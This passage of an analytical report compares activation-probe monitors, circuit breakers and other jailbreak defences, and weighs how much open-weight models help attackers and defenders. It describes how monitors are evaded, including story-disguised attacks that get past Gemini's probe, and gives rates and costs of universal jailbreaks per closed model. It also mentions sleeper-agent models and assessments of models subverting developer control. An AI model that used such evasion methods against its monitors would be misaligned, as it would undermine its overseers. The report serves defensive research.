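| New harmful request | (5, 4) | 0.9 | 71% |
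| The same request with a jailbreak | (3, 2) | −1.9 | 13% |

As the last row shows, a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal direction would also evade a probe that relied on that direction, so a useful probe has to detect a sign of harm that the jailbreak doesn't remove.

Probes add almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate model with 4 billion parameters, used as a filter, would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

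### From image networks to language models

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study image classifiers. They attached probes to successive layers and measured how well each one identified what was in a picture. In ResNet-50, a network whose trained weights were public, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they list. They compared probes to thermometers because probes measure a network without affecting it. They wanted to understand and debug networks, and did not discuss misuse.

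In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to language models, mainly the open-weight LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families. They looked for concepts such as honesty and harmfulness in the models' activations. To find harmfulness in Vicuna 13B, they paired 64 harmful requests with 64 harmless ones and extracted the main direction along which the paired activations differed. Using this direction, they correctly classified more than 90% of new requests.

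Accuracy stayed above 90% when Zou and colleagues added jailbreaks, including one that got past Vicuna's refusal training in the vast majority of cases. The model complied with requests that were still identifiable as harmful from its activations, so a monitor that read those activations could catch jailbreaks that refusal training had missed. Arditi and colleagues later found that a jailbreak made harmful requests look harmless along the refusal direction. The two results are compatible if harmfulness and refusal have different directions, but they could also differ because the studies used different models and jailbreaks.

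Zou and colleagues also used the signal as a defence by amplifying it while the model ran. Vicuna then refused 83% of harmful requests that included an automated jailbreak, up from 16%, but followed 92% of harmless requests, down from 98%.

The study closest to the commercial systems is *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and ran further experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, all open-weight models. The probes were trained to detect conversations in which the model's output could lead to significant harm. This category is much broader than jailbreaks and includes people asking for medical or investment advice.

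The probes performed about as well as separate monitoring models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using around a millionth of the computation. But when McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a system that blocks users. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a probe with these error rates would correctly flag 430 out of a million conversations and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 96% of its flags would be mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore proposed a cascade, in which a probe checks every conversation and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. In their tests, the cascade worked better than either monitor alone across a range of budgets.

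Probes can also fail on text that differs from their training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined a method for detecting deception that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Its probe learned from simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.96 on tests such as detecting concealed insider trading, but it sometimes flagged honest replies.

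When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe in the same way on the open-weight Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.374 on one collection of lies, which is worse than guessing. But probes trained on examples from the test collections scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. The activations usually contained the necessary information, but a probe trained on simple examples often failed to detect it. A company that copies a published probe therefore needs training data that resemble its own traffic.

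### Probes in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They write that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. This is direct evidence that a closed developer relies on the technique, although "informed" doesn't specify how closely the deployed probes match the ones in the paper.

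The main problem Kramár and colleagues faced was long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over every token, so a short harmful passage in a long document hardly affects the result. If ten consecutive harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 each and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99, which looks harmless. The design they selected scores every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest score, here 5. It also learns which tokens within a run should count most.

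The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed. In the last column, another Gemini model had disguised each attack as part of a story.

| Detector | Attacks in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

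The selected probe almost solved the problem of long prompts and caught more of the known jailbreaks than Flash. But it missed twice as many of the disguised attacks and barely improved on the simple probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and Flash decides those in between. At one setting, the cascade had a lower error score than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade only matched Flash. Matching it so cheaply is still a major practical gain, because running a second large model on every request could double a company's costs.

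The clearest technical link between open-weight research and the Gemini work is the rule of keeping the highest-scoring run of tokens, which came from McKenzie and colleagues. The rule was not among the best in their tests on Llama, where simple averaging did better. It became valuable when Google applied it to prompts of up to a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues add that researchers had used similar rules to classify text long before.

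Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison on Gemma 2 9B with 12 public datasets, so outsiders can build on the results. A standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did about as well on Gemma as the best new designs, but on Gemini the same type of probe missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts. Google needed its own test data to choose a design that worked, because tests on public datasets alone would not have revealed this weakness.

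### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other Claude models generate the training examples from a written set of rules, called a constitution. According to Anthropic, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

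That version checked requests and replies separately, and attackers found ways to disguise both so that neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. They then reduced its cost by putting a probe in front of it. The final system, which they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, works in three steps:

1. A linear probe scores the model's activations throughout the conversation. It smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger it.
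2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, to decide whether to block the exchange.

Using both scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 exchanges recorded in earlier tests, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe worked best when it read every layer of the model, which requires access to all the activations.

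Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
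| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. The step that introduced the probe reduced compute eightfold, and the rest of the reduction came from using two stages, newer models and more efficient software.

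The final system is clearly hard to break, but there is little evidence that the probe made it harder to break. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have expected to find only 1.7 if the system were exactly as vulnerable as the version with two classifiers, so the difference could easily be chance. They also found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. The paid testers had found none for the version with two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

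The refusal rate of 0.05% compares most favorably with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original classifiers. In the table, it is about a third lower than the previous generation's rate and slightly higher than those of the two intermediate systems. It comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores real conversations without affecting users. The trial is good evidence about false alarms, but not about how well the system stops real attackers.

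Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other filters because attackers have much less control over a model's activations than over its output. Google's results cast doubt on this, because rewriting attacks as stories got 42.5% of them past the selected probe. Derya and Sunar also defeated JBShield, another defence that reads activations, when they could inspect the model. Attackers usually can't inspect a closed model, so its probe should be harder to fool.

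### How much came from open models?

Google and Anthropic both trained their probes on their own models, because a probe's weights fit only the activations of the model it was trained on. They could therefore take methods and design choices from open-weight research, but not a finished probe.

Anthropic had also researched probes itself. An early project used them to predict when "sleeper agents", models Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden harmful goal, were about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on the scale Natarajan and colleagues used. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for jailbreak detection on Claude 3 Sonnet models. The table traces the main parts of the two companies' probes to earlier work.

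| Part of the design | Earlier work | Model in that work | Use by closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Alain and Bengio | Image classifiers | Anthropic's probe; Google's starting point |
| Reading harmfulness from activations | Zou and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | Both companies cite it |
| Keeping the highest-scoring run of tokens | McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Google's selected probe |
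| Giving suspicious tokens more weight | McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Anthropic trains its probe with a related method |
| Moving average of token scores | Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic's probe; Google tested it for comparison |

The case for open-weight research is stronger for Google, which took a specific rule from a study of Llama and improved it. The influence on Anthropic is plausible but less direct. Cunningham and colleagues describe their training method as closely related to that of McKenzie and colleagues, but this does not establish that they got the idea there, and Anthropic credits its own interpretability research. Anthropic also developed the classifiers behind the probe and the constitution in-house.

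Cascades are older than either line of research. Kramár and colleagues trace them to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. A company can also build a cascade without probes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's cascade is a small classifier that checks the topic of a conversation.

### Circuit breakers and adversarial training

Google's and Anthropic's papers on probes don't describe using circuit breakers or adversarial training on embeddings in a product. Kramár and colleagues cite the 2024 paper that introduced circuit breakers, but as an earlier example of probing. Companies disclose little about how they train their models, so they may still use related methods.

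The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues suggests why a company might prefer probes. They considered building robustness into the model itself, for example with circuit breakers, but objected that this could harm the model's performance, make problems harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. A probe doesn't change the model, and a developer can replace it without retraining anything else. The objection about performance fits the evidence from Wertheizer and colleagues, whose retrained circuit breakers answered many harmless requests with gibberish. The other two objections would also apply to adversarial training, however well it worked.

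Developers of closed models train them to resist attacks, which is adversarial training in a broad sense. But a company can do this by collecting successful jailbreaks and training the model to refuse them, without the gradient-based searches of R2D2 or CAT. So if a company says only that it uses adversarial training, that is not evidence that it adopted either method.

### How often do closed developers adopt open techniques?

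Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that closed developers "frequently" adopt techniques and safeguards developed on open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. But they give no example or reference for the claim about adoption, so readers can't tell which techniques they had in mind or how many cases they knew of.

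The evidence from Google and Anthropic indicates that at least one jailbreak defence that researchers developed partly on open-weight models now helps to protect a major closed model. A second company has built a similar system. Ideas also pass between closed developers, as when Google tested Anthropic's moving average. The number of adoptions could be higher, because companies have little reason to publicise where their safeguards came from, but one well-documented technique is not enough to show that adoption is common.

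## How much do open weights help attackers?

Attackers can use an open-weight model as a surrogate for developing jailbreaks against closed models, or they can remove its safeguards and use it directly. Either use counts as attack uplift only if attackers do better than they would have without public weights.

### Transfer to closed models

In 2023, research on two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, showed that prompts prepared on open models could also break closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) summarises this history.

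In 2026 measurements, the success rates of attacks transferred from open models to closed ones vary widely. In *JailBound*, attacks prepared on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On other open models, they succeeded between 41% and 61% of the time. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prompts prepared on Qwen3 8B succeeded 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2.0% and 2.7% for GCG in the same test. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also reports high transfer rates from a single open model to closed ones.

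The 64.0% and 71.3% figures may be too high. They come from prompts that had already worked on the surrogate, so they may leave out requests for which the attack never found a working prompt.

Even an accurate transfer rate overstates uplift, because some of the prompts would have worked without any help from a surrogate:

uplift = success rate with the surrogate − success rate without it

For example, 21.4% of *JailBound*'s starting prompts worked on Llama 3.1 8B, and 41.2% worked after optimisation on the surrogate. If the two rates are comparable, optimisation added about 20 points, or roughly half of the final rate.

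*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attack images prepared on an open model with 7 billion parameters raised the success rate on GPT-5, a closed model, only from 24% to 26%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, also closed, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. These percentages are all even, which would fit a test of 50 requests, so the gain on GPT-5 may come from a single request. The researchers think their open model was too small compared with the targets.

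An attack's success on a surrogate model is also a poor guide to its success on the target. *JailBound* compares two kinds of attack, and the kind that usually did worse on the models used to prepare it transferred better to every target.

None of these figures isolates the effect of filters. *JailBound* lists filtering as one possible reason why closed models resisted more attacks, along with their size and training. The best evidence on filters is in *STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025). They built a research system from open models, with one filter on the input and another on the output. An existing attack never got past the system on their most dangerous requests. Their own attack succeeded 71% of the time when they could query the system and see which part had blocked each request, and 33% of the time when they prepared it entirely on a surrogate system.

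Commercial filters might do worse, because McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a company could tolerate. They might also do better, because the filters in the study were small models with no special training for the task.

In this experiment, attacks that queried the target succeeded about twice as often as attacks developed on a surrogate. The surrogate's main advantage was secrecy, since an attacker can prepare on it without sending the company anything that might get their account suspended.

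### AnchorRep, a defence against transfer

Open models also let defenders study why attacks transfer between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models and found that jailbreaks never transferred poorly between models with very similar activations, though transfer between less similar models varied.

AnchorRep, which Wertheizer and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from other models. It compares the defended model with a second model, the anchor, whose weights stay fixed. The two models' activations may have different lengths, so AnchorRep doesn't compare them directly. It gives both models the same prompts and compares the patterns of similarity among those prompts, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

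CKA = HSIC(K₁, K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁, K₁) × HSIC(K₂, K₂))

Each K is a table of how similarly one model represents each pair of prompts, after subtracting averages. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how well two tables match. CKA is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

If each activation were a single number, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two models' activations. Suppose four harmful prompts produce the activations 3, 1, −1 and −3 in the anchor.

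| Activations in the defended model | CKA with the anchor |
|---|---|
| 6, 2, −2, −6 | 1 |
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0.8 |
| 1, −3, 3, −1 | 0 |

The numbers in the first row are twice as large as the anchor's, but the pattern is the same, so an attack that exploits that pattern in the anchor might work on both models. Training pushes the defended model towards the last row.

Pushing too hard would damage the model's ordinary answers, so the full loss has four other terms:

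L = γL_CKA + αL_refusal + βL_coherency + εL_KL + δL_LM

- The refusal term moves activations for harmful prompts towards the model's refusal direction.
- The coherency term penalises changes to the original activations, five times as heavily for harmless and borderline prompts as for harmful ones.
- The KL term keeps the model's predictions on harmless and borderline prompts close to the original ones.
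- The LM term trains the model on example refusals, and is only for models that refuse too rarely.

Training the defence uses 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one processor. Wertheizer and colleagues then tried 2,000 GCG attacks, prepared on 20 different models, against five defended models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At most 1.1% of the attacks worked on any of the five. Before the defence, 36% had worked on Mistral 7B.

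Circuit breakers stopped these attacks about as well as AnchorRep did on Llama 3 and Mistral, but they led to gibberish in reply to harmless requests, and AnchorRep did not. AnchorRep has a different side effect, which Wertheizer and colleagues call hollow compliance, in which the model seems to answer a harmful request but describes made-up products or gives no usable detail.

The evidence that AnchorRep works is stronger than the explanation of why. Similarity between models from the same family strongly predicted transfer (a correlation of 0.91), but between families the correlation was negative (−0.34). When Wertheizer and colleagues removed the CKA term on Mistral, the transfer rate still fell to zero, but the model refused 32 percentage points more borderline requests than the original, compared with 4 points more under the full method. So the CKA term seems to keep the model useful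 rather than block attacks. Its weight also needs careful tuning, because refusals rose by 76 points at about a quarter of the chosen value.

The choice of attack is a bigger limitation. GCG now rarely transfers to closed models, so a defence against it may not prevent many real attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues also tested TAP, which rewords requests in readable prose, but they let it query the defended model directly. AnchorRep reduced TAP's success rate on Llama 3 only from 50% to 42%. The team did not test a closed model, and they leave open whether 30 harmful prompts would be enough for a much larger model. The developer of a closed model could test this fairly easily, since the method needs only the developer's own weights and a public model as the anchor.

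### Breaking closed models without a surrogate

Attackers often don't need a surrogate. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study done for the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested closed models for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons or hacking. They combined 67 known techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

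The table shows the results from July 2026. The costs for the last two models come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
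| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues had only black-box access. They sent fixed prompts through each company's API and deliberately left out attacks that use gradients or adapt to the target's replies, so they needed no surrogate to break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human expertise helped far more than a surrogate did in most of the transfer studies. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones.

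Open models did help FAR.AI build the test. Closed models often refused, so Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek V4-Pro to write many of the requests and three other open models to rate them. This help matters less to an attacker, who already knows what they want to ask.

The cost estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

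These tests don't show whether a surrogate would help against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It might help most against models like these, on which simple attacks usually fail. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a simple persuasion attack, which needs no surrogate, worked on 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. At 0.42%, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have an even chance of succeeding within about 165 tries, although Anthropic might suspend their account first.

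### Open models without safeguards

Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that people had retrained to lack safeguards. The count comes from a keyword search, so it probably includes many small models and near-duplicates. It also doesn't show how many people use these models, or what for.

The evidence of harm is clearer for image generators. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that combats child sexual abuse material online, which found that offenders prefer open models for creating such images. The models run offline on the offender's own device, where moderation and detection are unlikely. Open language models can also run offline, but that does not show that people misuse them as much.

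Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference safeguards make. They tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and gave each a score:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons or hacking. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests the model answers. The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

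The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. With their safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%, and their accuracy hardly changed. On the biology questions, accuracy was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and about 85% for the largest.

Suppose removing safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both of those models. The safety gap is then 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 for the largest. In this example, the gap widens only because the larger model has more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with size in both families. They would have missed this if they had tested only the released versions, whose scores stayed low at almost every size.

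The score is a crude measure of danger. A model that knew nothing would guess about 25% of the four-option questions correctly, so with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Knowing the answers to harmless test questions is also very different from being able to guide someone through an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only a proxy and that two families are too few to establish a general pattern.

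### How capable are the models that attackers can alter?

An open model's abilities limit how much it can help an attacker, even if it has no safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

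AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI does not know whether open models will match the large gains that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026, so the lag could grow again.

The open models' safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI easily got around the refusals. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. An attacker on a limited budget could therefore make many more attempts with an open model.

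The most detailed study of a single release, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), found only a small increase in risk. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to make its larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed a technically skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

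Retraining reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero. In OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the other three. In tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open model. It improved little at hacking and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

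The comparison with other open models probably overstates the marginal effect, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models too. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and used the results in deciding to release it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better training data or software tools might have made the altered model more dangerous.

The reassuring result on hacking is now out of date. Wallace and colleagues blamed most of the failures on general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Open models have since become much better at long tasks. In AISI's tests less than a year later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of a 32-step network attack before it stalled. The two studies used different simulations, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the improvement still seems real.

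Judging each release only by its marginal effect can also hide a growing risk. If ten successive releases each score 3 points higher than the best existing open model, each looks almost harmless, but together they raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

### Which kind of help is greater?

Attackers probably gain more from misusing open models directly than from using them as surrogates to develop attacks on closed models. Suppose that a transferred attack works 33% of the time, as it did against McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues' system, and that an open model without safeguards answers 95% of harmful requests. With one attempt per request, the transferred attack would be the better choice only if the closed model's answers were more than about 2.9 times as useful. They might be for a task that only the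 newest models can do, such as finding a software flaw that older ones miss. For most other tasks, an attacker would do better with a slightly older open model, which no company can monitor or switch off.

However, the extra help attackers get from open models depends on how well companies protect their closed ones. Someone who can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 gains less from an open model with similar abilities. If companies with weak safeguards strengthen them, more attackers will have a reason to switch to open models.

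Transfer could become a bigger or smaller problem. *ContextualJailbreak* suggests that larger open models produce attacks that work on a wider range of targets, so better open models may also be better surrogates. But developers of closed models can respond by adding filters or retraining their models.

Direct misuse is more likely to get worse, because open models are becoming more capable and nobody can repair copies already downloaded. Casper reports that even the best methods of making a trained model resist tampering fail within a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining. Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked about ten times better, but it may have to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related data in gpt-oss's pre-training, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

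## Could defenders have done the work without public weights?

As with attack uplift, a benefit to defenders counts as a benefit of public weights only if it would not have come without them. If open research brings a defence forward by six months, the benefit is the harm the defence prevents in those six months, because companies would have had it afterwards anyway. The benefit is larger if nobody would have found the defence without public weights.

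### If open releases had stopped in 2019

One argument for open weights, made in 2023, rests on a hypothetical in which everyone stopped publishing new large models in 2019. BERT, which fills in missing words, would have been the last big open language model. Researchers could still have studied BERT and image classifiers, but most of the outside work on the internals of language models would not exist.

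Research on jailbreak defences seems to have needed public weights for chat models. BERT would not have been a substitute, because it doesn't hold conversations and so has no refusals to suppress or strengthen. Without public chat models, Arditi and colleagues could not have compared 13 of them, and Zou and colleagues would have had no model on which to try circuit breakers. Linear probes would still exist, because Alain and Bengio introduced them on image classifiers in 2016.

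The argument also depends on a guess that even the largest companies had no more than about 50 people each working on alignment and interpretability, or a few hundred in total, while universities and hobbyists could supply many times more. Company teams follow one another's work closely and tend to pursue similar ideas, so outsiders are likely to explore a wider range.

A second claim is that closing weights would slow alignment research more than capabilities research. A company can build most AI products on someone else's model through an API, and it has commercial reasons to train stronger models whether or not anyone publishes weights. Alignment researchers have less funding and usually need to retrain a model or read its activations.

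This second claim is plausible but overstated. Its proponents say that almost nothing can be done to align a model through an interface, but D-Judge, which rewrites a model's replies, needs no access to the weights. Timm and colleagues also found universal jailbreaks in two closed models with only black-box access. Proponents concede that open models draw more people into machine learning, some of whom will work on capabilities. They also assume that companies would have given outsiders no more access without open models, although researchers with no alternative might have pressed harder for it.

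### Do open models still trail far enough?

The argument holds only while open models trail the leading closed ones by a significant margin. It would no longer apply if open models began to advance the frontier, or if someone published agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet.

In 2023, by the same argument, open models were not far beyond GPT-3, a 2020 model. The best open model is now about three months behind by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind at release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

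The lag may be even smaller in hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find security flaws. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tried on a test of developing working exploits, only those two did better.

Open models do not lead overall, so the condition has not clearly failed. But a three-month margin is hard to call significant, and GLM-5.3's score suggests that an open developer can catch up in a dangerous field by concentrating on it.

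The condition is about danger, though, not the value of the research. A closed developer learns more from a defence tested on a model three months behind the frontier than from one tested on a model three years behind. As the gap has narrowed, it has become easier to argue that open models are useful for research and harder to argue that releasing them is safe.

### Research inside the companies

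A company can do every kind of defence work on its own model. It can retrain the model, read its activations and test the result on the system customers use, which no outsider can do. Google and Anthropic both trained probes on their own models, so probes would probably have reached commercial products without open weights. They might have arrived later or worked less well, since Google's rule of keeping the highest-scoring run of tokens came from a study of Llama.

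Companies have less incentive to publish flaws in their models than defences for them. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists three discoveries about refusal training: automated searches over tokens can get around it, suppressing a single direction can remove it, and it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The company, which publishes open-weight models, argues that we know these things "only because researchers could study open weights directly".

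Any company could have made the same discoveries on its own model without public weights. But it would have had little reason to announce that its safeguards were shallow, and other developers might not have learned of the problem until attackers did.

Without public weights, the greatest loss would be replication by critics. At least five other teams have tested circuit breakers since Zou and colleagues introduced them, and none had to ask a company for access to a model. They found weaknesses in long conversations, a fault in the released Llama 3 checkpoint, and that models with the defence tended to answer borderline requests with gibberish. If a company had developed circuit breakers on a closed model and published the same favourable results, outsiders could have attacked the finished product but could not have retrained the defence or examined the model's activations.

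In-house research excludes everyone who doesn't work for the company. Publishing more of it would help, but Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

### Deep access for a few outsiders

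Anthropic's alternative is to let chosen outsiders see that information and report on it. In October 2026, it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. They work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

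The first results show how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might disagree. METR at least had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

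OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with four organisations, each on its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
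| Goodfire | The internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitors | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

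Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

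Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders employee-level access in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

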